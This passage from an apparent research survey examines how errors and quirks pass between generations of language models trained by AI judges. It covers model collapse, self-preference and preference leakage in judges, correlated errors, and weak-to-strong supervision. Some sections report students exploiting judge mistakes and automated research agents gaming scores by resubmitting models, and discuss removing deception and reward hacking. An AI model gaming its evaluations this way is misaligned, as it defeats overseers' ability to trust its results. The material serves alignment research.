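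The last assumption is that a student learns exactly what the accepted data contains. Under reinforcement learning, a student can instead exploit the judge's mistakes, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' study, and keeping the judge fixed does not prevent this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that students could reach the top score from the judge that trained them while a stronger reference judge gave them lower and lower scores.

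Training on a judge's corrections can also make a student worse. Rajput and colleagues derive a floor on the error that remains because of the judge's blind spots. If a student starts out wrong on 30% of questions and the judge misses 40% of those errors, corrections should bring the error rate down to about 12% and no lower. To look for this floor, they trained students on corrected versions of the answers the judge had rejected. Every student got worse, and none settled at the floor. In one run, the true error rate in the system's delivered answers swung between 14% and 32%, while the judge's estimate stayed near 3%. These were single runs at a small company, and a more careful training recipe might have worked.

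## The view that outside data and checks keep errors in bounds

Developers reuse their human-written text for each new model, test answers that can be checked, and step in when they notice a fault, as Bai and colleagues could once they saw their assistant telling hostile users that they were valued. Most of the loops behind the other two views are closed, meaning that each model learns almost entirely from earlier models and a judge. If the view in this section is right, developers' human data keeps r low by diluting what each model inherits, and good checks keep s low by not rewarding the trait.

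### Keeping the old data

The standard collapse experiments discard the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) keep all the data, so the tenth model trains on the original data plus nine generated batches.

They worked out the effect for linear models. The first model's expected squared error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of features and T is the number of examples in each batch. If each batch replaces the last, the nth model's error is n times as large. If all the batches stay, the multiplier is

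1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise moves the model only 1/i as far. Squaring that gives 1/i², and these terms shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

| Error as a multiple of the first model's | 1st model | 2nd | 10th | 100th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batch replaces the old data | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | grows without limit |
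| Generated data only, but more each round | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | grows slowly, without limit |
| All data kept | 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 | levels off at 1.64 |

The middle row, which is approximate, shows that larger training sets alone don't explain the result. They slow the growth in error, but the growth stops only when the old data is kept.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the originals, the error on real test stories rose every time. By the eighth round, one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the old stories alongside the generated ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the originals, so the data that protected these models came from outside the line of models but not from people.

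The results for images were weaker. In a series of models that generated faces, the error kept rising even when all the data was kept, though much more slowly than when it was replaced. The later faces still varied in broad ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The paper also cites an earlier study that used a different kind of network and a much smaller dataset, where quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

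The proof also covers only random noise, which pushes one model up and the next one down. This is a bigger problem for the question of inheritance, because a judge's quirk pushes every generation the same way. Suppose the true value is 100 and the judging adds 1 to each new batch. If each batch replaces the old data, the tenth model is at 109 and the hundredth at 199. If all the data is kept, the tenth is at 101.9 and the hundredth at 104.2. This drift is slow but has no limit, because the original data becomes an ever smaller share of the total.

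Adding new outside data in every round limits how far errors can grow. If half of each training set is new human data and the previous model supplies the rest, the line settles at 101. If only a tenth is human, it settles at 109. The data's original source matters. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learned only from stable sources.

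Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, tested real data as a defense against deliberately harmful preference labels. They adapted Ferbach and colleagues' airplane experiment, with simulated users who also ranked the other nine kinds of object. A hostile group then reversed 20% of the preference labels, choosing the ones that would do the most damage. Over the rounds, the generator came to produce mostly the kinds that users liked least. Reversing 20% of the labels at random did much less harm, although the results varied from run to run. The pictures stayed about as sharp, so a check on image quality would have missed the attack.

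Mixing in real pictures moved the output back toward the real mix of objects, but not toward what the users wanted. The real pictures contained no information about the users' taste, so they could only dilute the false labels. For a simple quirk, such as overusing a word, dilution may be enough, since human text uses the word at a normal rate. Dilution is less useful when the judge is meant to teach something that human text doesn't show, such as how an assistant should refuse a harmful request, because human data then weakens the judge's good influence along with the bad.

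### Which kind of collapse

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the alarm comes from confusion over terms. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of "model collapse". Some papers count any rise in error as collapse, and some only a rise without limit. Others count a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones.

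Whether keeping the data avoids collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that keeping the data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising, even though it stayed in bounds at twice its original level.

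Schaeffer and colleagues then compare the experiments with how companies pretrain large models. Nobody deletes the internet after each model, training sets keep growing, and filtering improves. Under those conditions, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, and they can't say how many or how fast. (Rylan Schaeffer is a lead author of both papers, so they are not independent support for each other.)

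Their argument applies to pretraining, and they accept that other settings may differ. Post-training may be one of them. If a developer has its newest judge label new comparisons for each model and drops the old ones, the judged data is replaced each time, even though the pretraining text accumulates.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, object that mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem. For a linear model trained on n examples, a share p of them synthetic, they find

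test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the true ones on average. More data shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. With σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and a synthetic share of 10%, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for 10,000 examples and 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 for a million. The hundredfold increase in data only roughly halves the error, whereas the same increase in purely real data would cut it to a hundredth.

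This result fits blind spots better than the noise theorem does, because the synthetic answers are wrong in a consistent way. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that departs from the real pattern as synthetic, so a human labeller with a fixed misconception would create the same floor. But "collapse" here means that improvement stops within a single generation, not that each model is worse than the last, so the formula is compatible with a bounded error. The floor can also be very low. With 1% synthetic data in the same example, it is 0.0001.

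The evidence from language models is mixed. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on mixtures of original and generated stories, even moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement, though the plateau was still a prediction. At larger scale, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily hurt. Rephrased versions of natural text mostly helped, while textbook-style text written by models often made results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

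### How good a check has to be

Keeping human data only dilutes errors. A check can remove them, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how good it must be in a simple case with two possible answers per question. A model writes the answers and gets a share p of them wrong. The judge keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The kept answers then contain right and wrong ones in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. With unlimited data, the student learns whichever side has the majority, so the selection works if

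p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With a judge that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is wrong 70% of the time can still train a perfect student. But if the model is wrong more than 75% of the time, the student learns the opposite of the truth. Without a judge, that threshold is 50%.

Feng and colleagues tested this by training a small network on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, five numbers that characterise a five-by-five grid of numbers. It came within 1% of the right answer on about 20% of grids. They then had it answer millions of new grids and trained new student networks on the results. A student trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original data, did worse than the network that had produced them. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled.

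The network often produced a right answer but relied on the check to identify it. When it proposed 50 candidates per grid, at least one was right 60% of the time, but its own top choice was right only 19% of the time.

Imperfect checks also helped. Since the network was wrong about 80% of the time, the formula requires a judge that lets through less than a quarter of the wrong answers. In practice, students began to beat the original network when the judge let through about half of them, probably because wrong eigenvalues rarely agree with one another, so no single wrong answer competes with the right one.

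Errors from a blind spot agree with one another, and a threshold averaged over all questions can obscure them. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions overall but on 60% of those that involve converting units, always with the same mistake. The judge above has an overall threshold of 0.75, but if it can't tell right from wrong on unit conversions, its threshold for those questions is 0.5. The model's 60% error rate exceeds that, so the student learns the mistake. Filtering then improves the student on average but leaves it consistently wrong on unit conversions.

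The choice of judge isn't obvious either. In a second experiment, Meta's Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and its successor Llama-3 selected which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama-2's own selections worked better, perhaps because it favoured articles that were easy to learn from. Selecting by overlap with human-written summaries worked best. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring φ and ψ before training, which would have predicted this ranking but requires a sample of answers whose quality is already known.

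Code and mathematics already have outside checks, such as compilers, unit tests and worked solutions. These checks don't depend on the preferences of the model being checked, so they avoid the problem Yi and colleagues described, in which students converge on the judge's mistaken belief. But a unit test only catches the bugs it tests for, and much of what an assistant writes has no test.

### Repairing earlier faults

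A stronger version of this view is that later models could remove faults as well as contain them. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. The study examined ten faults, including deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

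For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on three to five public tests of the fault, and tried again. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. Most methods (74%) used text that the faulty model had written itself, so the improvement did not depend on imitating a better model.

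All ten faults became less common. In the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best method closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Sycophancy improved least and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the goal) improved most, with deception at 82%. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models, and mostly to Petri, an automated audit that holds multi-turn conversations. The improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one test. Outside checks seem to work better when there are several different ones.

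In the experiment closest to AI succession, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had a set of 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. So a model can remove many faults from a stronger successor with little data. However, the 65% may overstate the improvement because it is based on Petri scores, which Sonnet 5 also used to choose its data. Chen and colleagues measured the ten faults and a few side effects, so a quirk outside that list could have passed from Sonnet 5 to its student undetected.

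People supplied the most important part, the list of faults and the tests for them. Chen and colleagues note that some faults have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Others may appear only after days of independent work, which is too slow for an agent to try hundreds of fixes. The tests also only approximate behaviour in real use, and the study didn't check whether the repairs survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

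The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without doing better work. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cases, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a paper from Arcadia Impact, describes a similar problem in three case studies, where the measures the agents optimised often failed to capture what the task was meant to achieve.

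Faults without a good test are even harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents doing research could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. One reason, given in a forum version of the paper, is that agents that share weights, training and data tend to make the same errors, so ten studies that agree may be little stronger evidence than one.

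Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast such faults in the next generation from the record of earlier ones. That record contains only the faults that somebody eventually found.

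## Whether AI judges favour models like themselves

One taste a judge might have is for writing that resembles its own. A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own answers above their real quality, and family preference when it does the same for related models, such as a smaller version of itself. If such a judge picks training examples from several models' answers, it will pick too many from related models, and the next student will resemble the judge more than quality alone would justify.

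Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measure the preference by comparing the judge with people and with unrelated AI judges:

preference for relatives = (related judge's rate − human rate) − (unrelated judges' rate − human rate)

Suppose people prefer a model's answer in 50% of comparisons, unrelated AI judges in 55%, and a judge related to the model in 62%. AI judges in general overrate this model by 5 points, perhaps because it writes long answers, and the related judge overrates it by 12. The 7-point difference comes from the relationship. If everyone judged the same comparisons, this difference is simply 62 − 55, and the human rate isn't needed to calculate it. The human rate is still worth collecting because it shows the 5-point error that all the AI judges share.

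*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, applies the same idea to ranks. It takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places.

### Bias or better answers

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model facing a much weaker one could choose its own answer every time and be right. Early studies often compared a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers, so they counted better quality as bias.

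*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. The study used four families of open models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Every family judged every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers. The table gives each family's share of wins, counting a pair as half a win if the verdict changed with the order. The naive measure is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three.

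| Family | Wins from its own family's judge | Wins from the other three judges | Difference, in points | Naive measure, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | about 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | about 0 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 extra points. The naive measure makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, as the other families' judges agreed. The average across the four families was 6.7 extra points, and it barely changed when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs.

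These judges also changed their pick in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, and for Gemma the figure was 79%. Those pairs count as ties, which dilutes any family preference. The lift was 21 points among pairs with a stable verdict, but those pairs are a selected group, so the true figure for all pairs is uncertain.

Another correction compares a judge's choices with a reference verdict, or "gold judgment". *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this verdict from three strong models that are not in the comparison. These reference judges chose Qwen2.5-72B's answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 54.5% of the time. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, so it slightly underrated itself. Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50% of the time. Without the reference, the difference between the two models' choices would look like mild self-preference on one side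 or the other. But the reference agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100 comparisons, and it would not reveal a preference that all AI judges share.

Small models appeared to favour themselves far more than large ones did. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters overrated itself by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Guessing could produce much of that gap. If a weak model deserves to win 5% of comparisons but picks winners at random, it will choose itself half the time and appear to have a 45-point bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

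Tasks with known answers don't need a reference judge. On such tasks, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured themselves more, but that much of this was justified because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge was bad at. This matters because those are also the questions it is most likely to have answered wrongly. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the harm.

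*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-preference on open-ended tasks by comparing only answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 tasks, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point out of ten. The researchers then compared how often a judge chose its own answer with a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when none of the answers was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

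Those results depend on the answers in each pair being equally good. Two answers counted as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point, but the two scorers typically differed by 0.38 points on the same answer. Yang and colleagues got similar results with stricter and looser thresholds, but changing the threshold doesn't correct errors in the scores.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared AI judges with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the twelve cases where a judge rated its own answers or those of a related model, it favoured them, by between 5.2 and 11 points. How closely the models were related doesn't explain the exceptions. GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 10 points but underrated GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3 underrated its own by 3.2. After correcting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, *CAREBench* (2026),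 a test of how models handle risks to children, also found that judges were modestly more lenient toward models from their own family.

Correcting for answer quality reduces judges' preference for models like themselves but doesn't eliminate it. In the studies by Awuni and Mikhailov, which compare judges on the same answers, the remaining preference is mostly between 3 and 11 points, though a few judges show no preference or the reverse.

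Unrelated AI judges are just as necessary when a judge compares its own output with human work. If the judge chose its own output over a person's better work, the reason could be a general preference for AI writing rather than for its own.

### Preference leakage

AI judges can also favour their "students", models trained on their answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They used versions with no chatbot training so that the students wouldn't already have habits learned from another teacher. The three teachers then judged the students in pairs on two standard sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

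The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same student, which removes the student's quality from the calculation:

leakage for one student = (win rate from its own teacher − average of the two judges' win rates) / average of the two judges' win rates

If the teacher gives its student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%. The teacher's figure is 10 points above that, so the leakage is 10 / 50 = 20%. The final score averages this over the two students. When the two students' results mirror each other, as here, the score equals the gap between the judges in percentage points.

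With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, leakage was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Every large score involves Gemini, and three judges are too few to show whether leakage is usually strong or absent.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. The two can be the same model, one can have learned from the other, or both can belong to the same family. The researchers tested all three with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

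| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

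The inheritance case is the most relevant to a line of models in which each trains the next. GPT-4o taught a Mistral model, which then taught a fresh model, and GPT-4o favoured this second model almost as much as the first. The second step kept between 82% and 94% of the leakage. If every step kept that much, r in the earlier formula would be high, but one extra step can't show whether later steps would lose more.

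A judge seems to pass on much less of its manner through its choices than through its writing, at least in a single round. Leakage was 23.6% when the student imitated answers the judge had written, and 5.2% when the judge only chose between two answers and the student learned through DPO. Students that saw four of the teacher's answers in their prompt, with no training, scored −2.7%, which gives some idea of the noise.

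Mixing human writing or other models' answers into the teacher's data reduced leakage roughly in proportion to the drop in the teacher's share. Li and colleagues found no share below which leakage disappeared.

The smallest students Li and colleagues tested, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, showed the most leakage. They suggest that a small model learns mainly what recurs across the teacher's answers, such as format, and less of the substance. This is a guess, but it fits the results by type of question. Leakage was lowest in mathematics, where a definite answer leaves little room for taste, and higher in writing and programming, where several answers can be good. The human comparisons in PRIMEAPE follow the same pattern. Preference for related models averaged 5.3 points on how natural an answer sounded and 1.7 on how safe it was.

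### Recognition or familiarity

One proposed reason AI judges favour their own writing is that they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models' preference for their own text increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise it.

Recognition can't easily explain preference leakage, however. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify answers from their own students, the judges did about as well as chance. The answers did contain traces of the teacher, which the judges rewarded without being able to identify them. A small text classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82% of the time.

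Chae and colleagues separated the effect of judges' beliefs about authorship from the effect of style. Each of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. The selections contained no prose, so writing style could not affect the ratings. Some judges still rated their own selections higher. Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for such differences between selections and excluding two judges that each put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, they found no self-preference on average.

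When the selections were labelled, judges gave an average of about 4.9 to those marked "your own selection" and 4.5 to those marked as another model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges shifted in this direction. A developer can prevent this by not telling the judge which model made each selection, but a judge that can infer this might still favour its own.

The rival explanation is that judges prefer text they find predictable. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned a typical word piece a probability of about one half in answers from their own family, and about one quarter in answers from another family. Accounting for predictability in the statistical model reduced judges' preference for their own family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because well-written answers might be more predictable and also deserve higher scores.

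Rewriting answers in a different style reduced the bias in two studies, which suggests that style is part of the cause. Li and colleagues had another model change the style of the students' answers but not their content. Leakage fell from 17.5% to 9% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. In the study of gold judgments, putting both models' answers into the same lively style cut the bias of an untuned Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

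Chen and colleagues also found that after two different models were trained on the same data, each favoured its own output less. This may be only because the models had come to write alike. If so, both could still overrate their shared style, and a comparison between them would no longer detect it.

A judge's preference for familiar text can also affect training when all the answers come from the same student. In the recipe with eight answers per prompt, only score differences within the group count, so adding a point to every answer from a related student model would change nothing. But the eight answers will differ in how predictable the judge finds them, and if more predictable answers score higher, each round moves the student toward the judge's way of writing.

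### Mixed panels of judges

One remedy is to combine judges from several model families. If one judge in a panel of four adds 6.7 points for a model from its own family, the panel's average rises by only about 1.7 points. If both candidates have a judge from their own family on the panel, the two increases partly cancel.

The balance of model families on a judging panel affects the outcomes. Awuni and colleagues found that when only one of the two candidates shared a family with a judge, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. An all-Gemma panel disagreed with the balanced one 58% of the time, although most of that disagreement came from Gemma's tendency to choose whichever answer was shown first.

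Panels are less effective at correcting faults that their members share. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 out of 100 on agreement with people, slightly below the 49.4 of the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A vote of all twelve judges scored 45.7. The weaker judges lowered the vote's score, and even the best five often made the same mistakes.

Correcting a single judge may therefore help more than adding others. Li and colleagues used comparisons that humans had also judged to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students than wrongly marked them down. The difference was 17.8 points. Changing the prompt didn't help, and asking the judge to reason first reduced the difference only to 15.6. Estimating the bias from a separate set of comparisons and adjusting the judge's scores to offset it reduced the difference to 7.3.

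## Whether judge and student miss the same errors

A judge cannot correct a mistake it shares with its student, just as a panel cannot correct one that all its members make. If the student claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and the judge makes the same error, the judge will mark the claim correct and the student will keep making it. How often this happens depends on how many errors each model makes and how much those errors overlap.

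### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Raw agreement is a poor measure of overlap, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

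expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, and m is the number of options per question. The expected agreement is the chance that two independent models are both right, plus the chance that they pick the same wrong option.

If a judge and a student each answer 80 out of 100 five-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. The table compares two such pairs.

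| | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Only one right | Agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64 | 1 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 0 |
| Overlapping errors | 72 | 9 | 3 | 16 | 81% | 0.46 |

If the judge accepts an answer whenever it would have given the same one, it accepts 1 of the student's 20 wrong answers in the top row and 9 of them in the bottom row. The models are equally accurate in both rows, but the blind spot is nine times as large. The judge also gives the second student a score of 81% and the first only 65%, although both deserve 80%. (The published measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if their top choices differ.)

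Goel and colleagues looked for this effect on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate the models were and how similar they were to the judges.

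All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real accuracy, but after adjusting for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Self-preference may therefore be one case of a wider leniency toward models that make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. To show that similarity causes the leniency, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

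Work by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, described in the newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026), comes closer to a direct test. They studied activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. The oracles did significantly worse when they were built from the quirky model under study than when they were built from a safe one. The test was a worst case, with the quirks fully expressed, and it does not show whether an oracle built from an early version of a model could still audit a later version.

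### Whether errors are becoming more alike

Developers tend to use their best models as judges, so it matters whether better models share more errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes. This pattern held on two sets of test questions and in the individual subjects, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

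*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in other collections of models, the largest with 349. It also found overlap between models with no known connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions in one collection, and gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of those. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer.

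When every model gives the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. Faulty keys could also inflate the trend. Suppose two flawless models take a test whose key is wrong on 5% of questions. Both score 95%, so by chance they would agree on about 90% of questions, but they agree on all of them and get a similarity of 1. Faulty keys probably don't explain the whole trend, because the models in these studies still made plenty of real mistakes. But faulty keys will distort such comparisons more as models improve.

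Choosing a judge from a different family is an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it by having pairs of models judge the same claims. If one judge accepts a share p₁ of the false claims and the other a share p₂, then

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With ρ = 0.36, an average that Gorbett and colleagues found within families, this rises to 9.8%. With ρ = 0.26, the matching average across families, it is 8.2%. A developer could gain about as much by staying within the family and reducing one judge's error rate from 20% to 15%.

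The benefit of mixing model families was smaller still in the actual data. The study covered 15 open models from five families and used two methods to read their verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, two judges from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for judges from different families. With the other, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families slightly increased shared errors. These judges assessed a fixed list of claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's own answers.

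They also cite Kohli's result that nine leading AI judges together carry only about two votes' worth of independent information. That corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44 between any two judges, by the usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

### Whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes

So far this concerns what a judge misses. A student might still outgrow the judge, and OpenAI researchers tested this in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is

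share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student scores 0% if it only matches its supervisor and 100% if the bad labels do it no harm. (Anthropic's Claude agents almost closed this kind of gap in April 2026.) On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Students recovered only around a tenth when they had to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, as a judge does.

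Goel and colleagues repeated the language experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the students they trained 82.5%, and students trained on correct answers 86.3%. The supervisors' students again closed a little under half of the gap between their supervisors and the students trained on correct answers.

The supervisor's own students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. So at most about 28% of these avoidable errors passed from supervisor to student, and the student may have made some of those anyway. But both the supervisor and the student trained on correct answers were wrong on about 11% of all questions. These shared errors made up about half of the supervisor's mistakes, and its labels could not correct them.

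Students gained more on tasks where their errors initially overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. A student therefore learns less from a supervisor that makes similar errors, which is a disadvantage of choosing a judge from the student's own model family.

As in the earlier example of unit conversions, a student is more likely to copy mistakes that follow a rule than scattered mistakes, which give it no pattern to learn. Later work is consistent with this. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes how a student can surpass its supervisor by correcting wrong labels and by extending what it has learned to cases the labels don't cover.

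A student can learn even its supervisor's scattered errors if training goes on too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a student can eventually fit its supervisor's mistakes as well as its knowledge. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that copies every label isn't guaranteed any improvement.

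### Judging work that has no answer key

Researchers could count the errors in all these experiments because they had the right answers. Much of the work developers would like to automate, including deciding which research is worth doing, has no right answers to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between AI safety research proposals as well as experienced researchers do.

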